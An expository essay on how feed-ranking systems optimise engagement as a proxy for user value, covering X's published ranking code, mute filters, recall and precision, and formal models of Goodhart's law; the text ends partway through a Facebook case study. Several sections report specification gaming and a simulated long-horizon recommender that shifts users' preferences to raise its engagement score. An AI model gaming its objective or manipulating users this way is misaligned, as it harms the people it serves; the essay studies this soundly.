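# Proxy failure in recommender and feed-ranking systems, and why blocklists of known patterns break down

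## What does a feed-ranking system optimise, and where do a user's filters act?

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show each person from far more than anyone could look through. Shops use recommenders for products, and streaming services use them for films. On social media, they choose and order the posts in each user's feed by predicting behaviour, such as whether the user will click on a post, watch it to the end or reply to it. What people want from a feed is hard to record, so these systems use behaviour, which is easy to record, as a proxy. Behaviour only loosely reflects what people want, and many users who dislike the posts they see filter them themselves by muting words, blocking accounts and subscribing to lists that other people maintain.

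How much such a filter can do depends a good deal on where it acts in the ranking system. Suppose a user recovering from an eating disorder wants no diet content in her feed and has muted "diet", "calories", "keto", "weight loss" and a dozen other terms.

### One refresh of a feed

X is the platform to examine because it publishes its ranking code, while YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Facebook keep theirs private, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The company had also published ranking code in 2023, when it was still called Twitter. The first release of the present system's code, on 20 January 2026, left out the numerical weights. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported a fuller release on 13 August, which included the working weights. Those weights may already be out of date, because on 20 October X's owner,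 Elon Musk, announced two changes that make the feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. The order of the main steps stayed the same from January to August.

X (2026) explains in the README of its May release that the system first loads the user's record (whom she follows and what she has liked, replied to and shared) and then gathers posts from two sources. One is a store of recent posts by accounts she follows. The other is a search across the whole platform. One neural network turns her history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the search returns the posts whose numbers best match hers. The posts from both sources form the candidate pool, the items fetched for one user at one moment. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, puts the pool at a few thousand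 posts.

Next, a set of filters removes duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen and paywalled posts she cannot open from the pool. Two of the filters depend on her own settings. One drops every post that contains a muted word, and the other drops every post by an account she has blocked or muted. On X, these filters run before scoring, so a muted post never reaches the ranker, the part of the system that scores candidates and orders them.

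The remaining posts go to the ranker. On X, this is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models. For each post, it estimates the probability that the user will take each of a range of actions. The May README lists fifteen, including liking, replying, reposting, watching a video, following the author, pressing "Not interested", blocking the author and reporting the post. (The August code has about sixty, by the blogger's count.) The company says it removed every hand-made feature, and the model works out what is relevant to each user from their past actions.

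A weighted sum then turns these probabilities into one number:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of that action)

An invented example with two posts shows how the weights affect ranking. One post is a friend's video of a hike, and the other is a stranger's "what I eat in a day" video whose caption contains none of the user's muted words. She watched many similar videos while she was ill, so the ranker predicts a high probability that she will watch this one to the end. In this example, a like has a weight of 1, a press of "Not interested" has a weight of −10, and only the weight on watching to the end varies.

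| | Friend's hike | "What I eat in a day" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Probability of watching to the end | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Probability of "Not interested" | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| Score if watching weighs 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Score if watching weighs 1 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

With the lower weight, the hike scores 0.30 + 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.38 and comes first, but with the higher weight it comes second. The order flips at a weight of 0.825. Someone at the company has changed the ranking by editing one number, while the videos and the user have stayed the same. Platforms edit these numbers often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* observed of the code that Twitter published in 2023.

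Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, written for a Russian security site, that X's August code gives a like a weight of 0.5 and "Not interested" a weight of −43.2. Negative actions get large weights because they are rare. The average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. After the release, people began to repeat that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added a note to correct them. The formula multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that one viewer will take that action, and does not count the likes or reports a post has already received.

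After computing the sum, X's code applies several rules that can matter as much as the weights. By the blogger's reading, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%. A post by someone the user does not follow keeps 75%, which would lower the eating video from 0.55 to 0.41 and put the hike back on top. Another rule can lift a post by a little-known author to around the fifteenth slot, and a final step spreads out similar posts.

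The system then selects the 50 highest-ranked posts, runs a last check for deleted, spam and violent material, and shows 35. It selects 15 extra so that removing posts at this stage doesn't leave gaps in the feed.

Other platforms seem to work similarly, though the evidence is thinner. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) uses a general description from Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, in which a platform removes items that break its rules, narrows the rest to about 500 candidates, scores them and then reorders them for variety. Their sample formula rewards likes, comments, shares and viewing time, and subtracts points for probable fake accounts, low-quality news and clickbait. They add that no real platform optimises for engagement alone, but the subtracted terms are judgements about categories of content that the platform has defined, and none of them measures whether this user is glad to have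 seen the post.

### What the score stands in for

*Engagement* means measurable behaviour towards an item, such as a click, like, comment, share or watch time. Our user watching the eating video to the end counts as engagement, whatever she felt while watching.

*User value* is how good an item is for the user by her own considered judgement. A video has negative user value if she would say the next morning that she wishes it had never appeared. Brown describes the same gap using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between the desires people simply have and the desires they endorse on reflection. The user wants to watch the video but does not want to have that desire. Brown objects that current recommenders frustrate people's reflective desires because behaviour carries so little information about them.

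A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what is wanted. The weighted sum is a proxy for user value. It is useful because people mostly like the posts they press "like" on, and a ranker that ignored behaviour would fill the feed with posts in languages the user cannot read. But it can err consistently in one direction. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that a Stanford-led study found that X's feed treats outrage as a sign of interest.

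*Specification gaming* is scoring well on the stated objective while defeating its purpose. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes it among the failures in which an AI system does exactly what its programmers told it to do, but not what they meant. For example, if a company tells its ranker to maximise watch time, hoping for a feed of absorbing videos, the ranker can score very well by promoting videos that promise an answer in the title and hold it back until the final seconds. This can happen without a bug in the ranker, because the objective doesn't include whether the wait was worth it.

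*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure which tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people make the measure their target. On a platform that shows posts in order of time, for example, a post with many replies is probably one that people found worth discussing. If the ranker rewards replies, authors learn to plant small mistakes in their posts so that strangers will correct them. Reply counts then rise but become a less reliable guide to which posts are worth discussing.

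Platforms use engagement partly because it is plentiful. Even a user who never presses a button produces data, since the app can time how long each post stays on the screen. The system also learns within seconds whether its prediction was right and can train on the result. Revenue also rises with engagement, because the large social platforms make most of their money from advertising and can show more advertisements to people who stay longer. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, took $46.6 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2025, according to PPC Land.

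User value is harder to measure, because a platform has to ask users about it and can't ask about every post. X's code includes a feed survey, which goes in the twelfth slot when it appears. Such surveys get few answers, and only from people who choose to respond. The answers may also be unstable, since people form some preferences only when asked about them, as Brown notes from the psychological literature. In our user's case, the eating video might lead to a bad evening two days later, which none of the platform's logs would record.

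### Where each control acts

A user who objects to this has perhaps half a dozen controls. Some remove items from the pool without changing the scores of the rest, while others only change scores.

Muting a word only removes posts from the feed. X's ranker scores each post against the user's history, independently of the other posts in the batch, so removing one post does not change the predictions for the others. The freed slot goes to the next-ranked candidate. Muting a word also doesn't seem to give the ranker a training signal, since the README's list of predicted actions includes muting an author but not muting a word. Our user's muted list therefore blocks diet videos that contain a listed word, but does not change the prediction that she will watch diet videos to the end.

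Blocking an account removes all its posts from the user's feed. On X, a block probably also has a small effect on ranking, because the ranker predicts whether a user will block or mute an author and gives both predictions negative weights. A model has to learn from past blocks to predict new ones, so a block may also lower the scores of similar accounts. This is an inference from the published formula, and nobody outside X can easily check how large the effect is.

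A subscribed list is a set of words or accounts that someone else maintains and that the user applies to her own feed. A recovery charity might keep one for people in our user's position. It removes matches in the same way as a private list, but she also benefits from other people's time and experience. A *blocklist* is any list of words, tags, accounts or sites whose matches the system removes from the feed, whoever wrote it.

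The "Not interested" button is a *feedback control*, which sends the ranker a signal that affects scores but doesn't guarantee removal. Suppose our user presses it on several eating videos, and the predicted probability that she will press it on the next one rises from 0.010 to 0.030. With watching at a weight of 1, and before any later discount, that video's score falls from 0.55 to 0.35. It now ranks below the hike but stays in the pool, and she will see it if the other posts score low enough that evening. Even a post whose negative terms outweigh its positive ones stays in the pool. On the blogger's reading, the August code gives such posts scores in a narrow band just above zero, below all the others. The Knight Institute approved of this kind of control because a user can improve her feed by spending some time on it, though it would have preferred something more explicit.

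It is harder to tell where topic settings act. In June 2026 Instagram extended to its main feed a feature called Your Algorithm, which lets people choose the topics they want to see (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). They cannot use it to ask for more posts from the accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). Instagram's ranking code is private, so an outsider cannot tell whether a topic that a user turns down is removed or only ranked lower. On X, the system loads the user's followed topics at the start of a refresh and has a separate source of candidates by topic, which suggests that the setting there mainly affects which posts enter the candidate pool.

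A plain-language request can both filter and rank a feed. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built for the social network Bluesky, in which a user says in ordinary sentences what feed she wants. A large language model picks out the posts that fit her description and rates them, and those ratings set the order, whereas a filter laid over the platform's feed leaves the order to the platform's own score. The result depends on the description, though, and Popowski and colleagues found that people leave out a lot of what they care about until someone questions them. Our user's list of muted words is presumably incomplete too, because she listed the ones that came to mind.

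### Recall and precision

*Recall* and *precision* measure how well a filter works. Recall is the share of unwanted items that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed items that were unwanted.

Suppose that over one week the pools fetched for our user contain 50 diet posts she would reject. Her muted words remove 25 posts, of which 20 are these diet posts and five are others, such as a joke about calories in a physics class. The filter's recall is 20 out of 50, or 40%, and its precision is 20 out of 25, or 80%. The ranker scores the remaining 30 diet posts as it would any others.

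She can raise recall by muting more. If she adds the bare word "weight", the filter might catch ten more diet posts, along with fifteen posts about paper weight, the weight of evidence and a friend's newborn. It would then have removed 50 posts, 30 of them unwanted, so recall would rise to 60% and precision would fall to 60%. Platforms face the same trade-off in their own filters. X sets one spam label to catch as much spam as possible, which produces more false alarms. A post with this label can disappear from recommendations to strangers while the author's followers still see it. A false alarm matters little to a reader who never asked for the post, but it matters more to someone who chose to follow the author.

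The right balance between precision and recall depends on how much harm each kind of error does. For a football fan avoiding a match result, one post that gets past the filter spoils the evening, but losing a few unrelated posts doesn't matter. Our user might well accept poor precision too, at least early in her recovery, but she can't easily measure precision or recall. She notices the diet posts that get through if they reach a visible slot, but she never sees what the filter removed, so she can't count the diet posts it caught or know that it also removed the newborn post.

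## Why does maximising engagement come apart from what users want?

The gaps in our user's list of muted words matter because the ranker's score doesn't closely follow her considered judgement. If it did, the diet posts that got past the list would rank low in her feed. Engagement differs from user value for at least four reasons: the ranker picks the posts that score highest on a noisy measure, users act on impulse, the ranker learns from behaviour it helped to produce, and authors make whatever the ranker rewards. A platform could fix any one of these and still have the other three. Most of the research on them is mathematical modelling, so the conclusions depend a good deal on what each model assumes.

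### Choosing the top of a noisy measure

Suppose the engagement a post gets from a user is the sum of its value to her and everything else that keeps people watching, such as a loud thumbnail or a dull train journey. Suppose also that the two parts are independent, that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on zero, and that value has a variance of 1 while the other causes have a variance of 4. The best estimate of a post's value from its engagement is then

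expected value = 1/(1 + 4) × engagement = 0.2 × engagement

where the fraction is value's share of the total variance. One more unit of engagement adds only 0.2 units of expected value. The other 0.8 comes from the thumbnail and the train.

In a pool of 1,000 posts, the highest engagement is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, or about 7.2 units here. The top-ranked post therefore has an expected value of about 1.45, compared with about 3.24 if the ranker could sort by value itself. Ranking by engagement gives the user 45% of the expected value that ranking by value would, and this percentage is the same at every rank because it equals the correlation between engagement and value. There is also a roughly one in twenty chance that the top post has negative value, meaning the user would rather not have seen it.

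Ranking by engagement still helps her a lot, because a post picked at random has an expected value of zero and an even chance of being negative. With bell curves, more engagement always means more expected value. The platform only goes badly wrong if it treats the whole 7.2 as value.

Heavy tails change this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the same measure, the sum of a goal and a discrepancy, and calculated how well it tracks the goal among only the top scorers. With normal distributions, the correlation at the top shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. In another case, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy follows a power law, under which extreme values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. As selection gets stricter, the expected goal rises, then drops sharply, and ends up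 where it would have been with no selection. They call Goodhart's law strong when measure and goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers, and weak when further optimisation is merely useless.

A small example shows how the correlation between score and value can turn negative among posts that reach the feed. Suppose a post's score is its value plus a discrepancy, and the bar for reaching the feed is a score of 100. Discrepancies follow a power law in which those above any level x average 1.5x. A worthless post needs a discrepancy of at least 100, so the worthless posts that reach the feed score 150 on average. A post worth 1 needs a discrepancy of at least 99, so those that reach the feed have an average discrepancy of 148.5 and an average score of 149.5. The worthless posts in the feed therefore score slightly higher on average, and a ranker that keeps raising the bar favours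 them.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang turn this into a rough rule for power-law discrepancies. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9 over the whole pool, selecting less than about the top half can be counterproductive. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. X's system shows 35 posts from a pool of a few thousand, or roughly 1%, and nobody would expect likes and watch time to correlate that closely with what users want.

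The rule may not apply to feeds. If the goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy, the measure works very well for the highest-scoring posts. El-Mhamdi and Hoang expect heavy-tailed discrepancies in recommenders partly because feedback loops produce heavy tails in networks and in finance, though they call this part of their argument speculative. A score like X's also has an upper limit because it is a weighted sum of probabilities. With such a limit, a huge discrepancy can only come from a post that is extremely bad for the user, so the danger depends on how bad the worst posts in the pool are.

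### Acting on impulse

Some of the other causes of engagement work against the user's good, though the calculation so far treats them as unrelated to it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and wonders whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may hope that somebody takes the bowl away.

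Their model splits a user into an impulsive self and a considering self, and takes the considering self's preferences as the person's real ones, which fits the definition of user value. She meets a stream of items one at a time, and four numbers describe what happens:

- v is the average value of an item while she still wants to be there.
- W is what the same time would be worth to her elsewhere.
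- q is the probability, after each item, that she still wants more. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's span.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that she goes on to the next one without making any decision. They call this moreishness.

A session has two phases. In the first she wants to be there. It lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings her v − W. Then she has had enough, but she can leave only when an item fails to hook her. The second phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W. Adding the phases gives

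expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected user value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The considering self can foresee all this, and doesn't open the app if the second line is negative. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, she wants five items. The results for different levels of moreishness are as follows.

| Moreishness (p) | Items consumed | User value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
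| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Sessions are longest, at 15 items, when p is 10/11, at which point the user gets exactly zero value. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement gives the user zero value. The platform sees engagement rise steadily until she abruptly quits. They link this to the familiar case of a heavy user who announces one day that she is deleting her account.

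Sessions also get longer when the content improves. If they grow from five items to ten, the user's value may have doubled to 20 because q rose to 0.9, or halved to 5 because p rose from zero to 5/6. The platform can't tell which happened from session lengths alone. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants its users to be happy and earns nothing from keeping them, so the failure doesn't depend on greed. A browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed on the user's behalf, using only her behaviour, would have the same problem.

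Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising user value if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally good. They also show that it can fail to maximise user value even without any impulsiveness, when the more engaging content has a longer span but a lower value, such as a long series of instructional videos where a short one would do. Some moreishness is tied to enjoyment, and increasing it then helps the user up to a point but hurts her after that.

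The model probably makes the platform look better than it is, because it assumes that the considering self decides whether to open the app and forecasts the visit correctly. Under that assumption, no user does worse than zero on average, but someone who opens the app out of habit could. Our user, who lies down to watch one video of a friend's hike and is still watching videos of strangers' lunches an hour later, may well be in that position.

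### Learning from behaviour the ranker helped to produce

The ranker predicts that our user will watch eating videos because she watched so many while she was ill, but she watched them partly because the feed kept showing them to her. The weaker claim here is that a ranker learns from behaviour that the platform itself has shaped. The stronger claim is that users' preferences change as a result, and that some rankers score higher by changing them.

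Theorems about drifting preferences describe model users. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) treats a user's interests as a list of numbers, one for each item, that may change after every round of recommendations and responses. The interests are weakly degenerate if they can drift arbitrarily far from where they began, and strongly degenerate if they also stay away once they have drifted. *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems* (2021) reports that earlier work had argued that a runaway loop arises under mild assumptions in a common type of learning recommender, unless the stock of items keeps growing at least linearly. The 2021 paper adds noise and sudden changes of interest, which the earlier work had left out. All such results assume a rule for how a recommendation changes a person's interest. If real interests fade or saturate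 instead of following that rule, the theorem is still true of the model but doesn't describe real people.

Whether a ranker can gain from changing its users depends on how far ahead it optimises. X's published formula scores each post by the user's predicted response to that post. Other systems use reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results added up over many steps, so an early recommendation can raise the total reward by making the user easier to please later. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this on simulated users. They based the users' behaviour on an economic model in which people drift towards preferences that are convenient to hold, and made users with certain tastes choose less randomly, which makes them easier to satisfy.

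The long-horizon recommender drove the simulated users' preferences away from where they started and into one small region. It reached an engagement of 7.49, against 5.71 for a short-sighted recommender. But when Carroll and colleagues scored the chosen items by the users' starting preferences, the long-horizon system got −0.08 and the short-sighted one got 1.99. When they used the preferences the users would have developed under random recommendations, the long-horizon system got −1.09 and the short-sighted one got 2.01. The short-sighted system also shifted users' preferences, though less.

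Tastes change all the time, and a user whose tastes a feed has changed may sincerely approve of the result. If user value means her considered judgement, somebody has to decide whether the judgement from before or after the change counts. Carroll and colleagues use the second yardstick to address this question, but they don't settle it. They treat the drift under random recommendations as probably harmless and flag large departures from it, and they concede that this will sometimes penalise a harmless change. They object to engagement as a measure because it gives preference change no weight, so a system that completely overwrote a person's tastes would look successful as long as she kept clicking.

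El-Mhamdi and Hoang ran a smaller simulation of what goes wrong when designers misjudge this effect. Each piece of content is a number, the user's true taste is 0.2, and her current taste is a weighted average of her true taste and everything the algorithm has shown her. The designers choose among 100,000 settings of the algorithm using a test that gives her true taste ten times its real weight, so they underestimate how easily her taste drifts. Across all the settings, test scores and real scores have a correlation of 0.8. Yet the setting with the highest test score, 61,099, scored only 986 with the real user, while the best available setting would have scored 56,539. The simulation shows that a test can correlate well with the real score and still select a very poor setting, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang say it is not compelling evidence about practice.

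There is field evidence for the weaker claim. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign for a social good. The campaign changed users' behaviour, the recommender learned from the change and reallocated their feeds between categories, and the change in engagement outlasted the campaign. The moderation effort had unintentionally made the platform more engaging. The paper uses the shifts in the feed and differences between users to separate the recommender's adaptation from simple persuasion, so it is better evidence that rankers absorb induced behaviour than that users' tastes changed. On the stronger claim, Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences happens in practice. Their simulation can't provide that measurement,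 because they designed it so that manipulation would be rewarded.

### Authors who are paid in reach

Everything described so far could happen with a fixed set of posts. A ranker can select existing posts that score well on its objective without pleasing anyone, even if their authors never intended this. Authors can also game the ranker by changing what they make.

Authors gamed the rankings of early web search engines. Engines such as AltaVista, launched in 1995, ranked a page largely by how well its words matched the query (Deepak P, Steinhoff and Simoes, 2024, *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search*). Site owners responded by stuffing their pages with keywords, sometimes in hidden text, and a good match stopped being a sign of a relevant page. AltaVista was still applying the same rule, but people had rewritten their pages to suit it. Better training data can correct a ranker's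 mistakes about existing posts, but authors will study whatever rule replaces the old one. Deepak P and colleagues doubt that secrecy helps for long against many intelligent adversaries, and repeat the advice to choose a simple proxy that those adversaries can't easily influence.

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, built a formal model of the contest. Each creator makes one post and chooses how much quality to put in and how many tricks, such as a sensational headline. Both raise engagement, and tricks are the cheaper way to raise it. A creator earns 1 if the platform shows the post and pays for the effort either way. In their simplest example,

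user value = quality − tricks/t + a

engagement = quality + tricks

where t is the user's tolerance for tricks and a is what a post made with no effort is worth to her. The user reads a post only if its value to her is at least zero.

Suppose that tricks take no effort, all users are alike, and a = 1. Any creator whose post still has positive value to users can beat competitors by adding tricks to gain engagement, so all creators add tricks until that value reaches zero. If the platform recommends at random instead, creators gain nothing from effort, so they make posts with neither quality nor tricks, and users get a value of 1 from each. Users are therefore worse off with the engagement feed, even though its posts are better made. Immorlica and colleagues prove that random recommendation is strictly better for users whenever they are all alike and a is positive. With two types of user, either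 method can be better, so the result doesn't hold in general.

Two more of their results are counterintuitive. Quality and tricks rise together, because a creator who adds tricks has to add quality to keep people reading, so even excellent posts carry clickbait headlines. And when tricks require more effort, the average quality that users consume falls, because creators put effort into tricks that would have gone into quality. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms may improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, as Twitter did in 2023, because creators no longer waste effort working out how to game them. Users may not notice much benefit, though, because when tricks take no effort and users are alike, tricks cancel out the benefit users get from quality.

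The model has little support from real data. Immorlica and colleagues used a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users judged the top tweets in their feeds, with the author's apparent anger as a proxy for tricks and the number of likes as a proxy for quality. The correlation between anger and likes was 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. But likes are themselves a form of engagement, so the same correlations would appear if anger attracted likes regardless of quality. The model also generously assumes that the platform knows every user's values, which no real ranker does, and never recommends a post with negative value.

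Ranking by engagement may not even maximise engagement once creators respond to it. When there are many distinct types of user, each creator aims at one small group and invests little. Immorlica and colleagues construct a case of this kind where ranking by quality would produce more total engagement. In their simplest example, this can't happen if all users are identical.

### A click counts the same whatever the item was worth

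Even when users aren't impulsive and authors aren't gaming the system, a platform that counts clicks loses information, because a click shows that a user preferred an item to the alternatives but not by how much. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, estimated how much users might lose as a result. In their model, the platform shows two items at every visit, and the user takes whichever is worth more to her at that moment, or neither. Popular items are worth about the same to everyone, 1 on average in the main example. Niche items are worth −1 to most users and a great deal to a small fraction p of users. If p is 1%, each fan values them at 99, which makes the average over all users zero.

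Engagement here is the number of visits on which the user takes something. Besbes and colleagues prove that when p is small enough, showing two popular items on every visit maximises engagement. A typical user then takes something on 84% of visits. Swapping one popular item for a niche one lowers that to 76% for anyone who isn't a fan of the niche item. For the few fans, the swap raises it from 84% to nearly 100%, so an item worth 99 to them adds only a little to their measured engagement.

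The alternative they propose starts by showing one popular and one niche item. It updates its estimate that the user is a fan after every visit, and returns to two popular items once the estimate falls below its starting value. If fans are very rare, it switches back after a single visit on which the user passes over the niche item, and about nine in ten non-fans pass over it the first time. The next table compares this policy with showing only popular items. The discount factor is the weight the platform gives the next visit relative to the present one, so a patient platform has a factor close to 1.

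| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in user value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A patient platform thus raises user value by half without measuring that value, and gives up almost no engagement. In the limit of perfect patience and very rare fans, the policy matches both the highest possible engagement and the user value that a platform could deliver if it knew every user's taste in advance.

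The 54% figure is somewhat suspect because it is an average that comes entirely from a tiny group, while everyone else loses slightly. The model assumes that this group's enthusiasm grows without limit as the group shrinks. Besbes and colleagues found the same pattern in numerical tests with other distributions of taste, and with a platform that knows nothing about them beforehand, when few users like niche items, so the pattern doesn't depend wholly on the extreme case. The model also assumes that looking at an item and passing it over does no harm, but an exploratory diet post harms our user when she sees it.

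### Is it enough to beat random choice?

*Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (Vendrov and Nixon, May 2019) argues that the most popular recommenders, including Netflix's, optimise measures that are only weakly correlated with what users care about. An engineer who worked on the Netflix recommender replied that this claim was unclear because nobody had said how to measure whether a recommender is aligned with its users' interests, and without a measurement nobody could tell whether things were improving. The engineer thought the systems were already aligned in the basic sense that people would certainly prefer Netflix's or YouTube's recommendations to a uniformly random selection. They added that few users rate anything, and that people say they want uplifting documentaries but then watch reality crime shows. The engineer asked which preference would be the true one if serving what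 users say they want made more of them cancel.

The engineer had a point about measurement. Vendrov and Nixon estimated that misaligned recommenders destroy a million years of healthy life annually by multiplying 2.4 billion hours of daily use by an assumed 1% loss in wellbeing. In October 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative". *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) partly answers the engineer. It describes real recommenders that their operators had modified, so at least some companies had been able to state an aim other than engagement precisely enough to build for it.

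To show that a platform is using the best available objective, however, somebody would have to compare it with other objectives the platform could use, not with random choice. In the noisy-measure example, a random post is worth 0 on average, the top post by engagement 1.45, and the best post in the pool 3.24, so engagement easily beats random choice but delivers less than half the value available. The comparison with random choice also takes the present stock of posts as given. Where authors respond to the ranker, as in the model of Immorlica and colleagues, that stock may be worse than it would be under another rule, though this probably matters less for Netflix, which chooses its catalogue, than for an open feed. Also, not everyone prefers recommendations to none. Another reader told the engineer of trying to turn YouTube's off because they led to more watching than the reader wanted.

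*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) analyses a 60-day Netflix experiment from early 2025 with 8.56 million subscribers. A control group kept the old recommender while the others received a series of routine improvements. The paper defines engagement as the overall volume of plays. Netflix could just as easily use this design to compare two ranking objectives, but a count of plays couldn't show which one left people better off.

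The engineer's best argument was that Netflix earns from subscriptions, not hours watched, so it should be aligned with what people will pay for. The model of Kleinberg and colleagues partly supports this, because in it the considering self decides whether to visit at all. A decision to keep subscribing should therefore carry information about user value that a long evening's viewing doesn't. But that decision shows only that the service is worth more to the subscriber than its price and the time it takes. In the table above, a subscriber at the 14-item setting gets a value of 1 and one at the five-item setting gets 10, yet both would be equally sure to stay, and anyone counting plays would think the first was the better customer.

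## In which documented cases did engagement work against users?

The Netflix engineer wanted a measurement before anyone called a recommender misaligned, but a platform's ordinary statistics can't provide one. If watch time is both the target and the only thing recorded, any increase looks like success. Finding out whether a feed worked against its users requires other evidence, such as a survey, a log of abandoned videos or a psychologist's view of what the feed contains. YouTube, Facebook and Twitter each have a documented case with some evidence of this kind, and courts and regulators have recently added more about young people's feeds. The quality of the evidence varies a lot. Researchers audited Twitter's feed under a preregistered plan, while most of what outsiders know about Facebook comes from leaked documents.

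### YouTube's move from views to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube's search and suggestions favoured videos that brought in views. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, a post from August of that year, YouTube conceded that this had rewarded videos that attracted clicks over videos that people went on to watch, and gave cleavage thumbnails as an example. Cristos Goodrow, a senior engineer at the company, gave Business Insider another example. People looking for footage of a famous punch would click on a video that promised it, find a man in his living room talking about the punch, and try another video, then another. The system counted every click as a success.

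Suppose someone opens three such videos, leaves each after 20 seconds, then finds the real clip and watches all four minutes of it. The bad videos get three views in total and the good one gets one. Measured by watch time, the bad videos get one minute in total and the good one gets four, so the order reverses.

The evidence came from YouTube's own logs, which recorded when people left as well as what they clicked. Goodrow said that a long string of clicks "didn't seem to be a good estimate" of the value viewers were getting, and that continued watching seemed a better one. YouTube switched its recommendations from clicks to watch time in March 2012, and TNW (2012) reported that search also began to favour watch time that October.

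Under the new target, YouTube said it would suggest videos that increased a viewer's total time on the site, including time spent on later videos. Some creators had already shortened their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, and others had made theirs longer to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that this might backfire and that they should instead make videos people wanted to watch.

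YouTube also took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found, and offered the immediate rise in watch time as evidence that the change had worked. That reasoning is circular, because the system now optimised watch time. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, sessions get longer when videos improve and also when they become harder to stop watching, and nothing in YouTube's post distinguishes the two. The company had a commercial reason not to examine the difference closely. Its viewers watched four billion hours a month, which it compared unfavourably with the several hours a day that households spent watching television.

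YouTube later added surveys. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), Goodrow explained that these ask some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and that YouTube counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Few people answer, so a model predicts the ratings everyone else would have given. Goodrow also disclosed that views fell by 20% when YouTube first used watch time in its recommendations. The company accepted the drop because it thought the remaining views were worth more.

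A predicted star rating is still a proxy, though probably a closer one, since it starts from a viewer's opinion of the video. YouTube has not disclosed how much weight it gives the rating relative to watch time. The case is good evidence that clicks were a poor guide to value and that a platform could see this in its own data. It is much weaker evidence about watch time, because YouTube has published no comparison of how viewers felt about the time they spent watching before and after either change.

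### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's January 2018 feed change is more troubling because the company was trying to make the feed better for people. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, announced that the feed would show more posts from friends and family and fewer from publishers and brands, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The company argued that talking with people you know is good for wellbeing and passive scrolling less so. It therefore needed to measure conversation, and called its measure "meaningful social interactions."

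Hagey and Horwitz (2021) read Facebook's internal documents and reported its ranking weights in the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare with no added text was worth five, and a substantial comment was worth 30. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in the Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, found that reactions had been worth five likes since 2017, and that the angry face counted as much as the heart.

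In an invented example of what these weights favour, the first post is a cousin's wedding photo and the second is a stranger's attack on a local school.

| | Wedding photo | Attack on the school |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Probability of a reaction | 0.02 (heart) | 0.06 (angry) |
| Probability of a substantial comment | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| Score with reactions at 5 | 0.55 | 1.25 |
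| Score with the angry reaction at 0 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

The photo is six times as likely to get a like, but the attack gets more than twice the score. Most of its lead comes from comments, and a furious comment earned points just as a kind one did. (Facebook also adjusted the points for how close two people were, which would help the cousin.)

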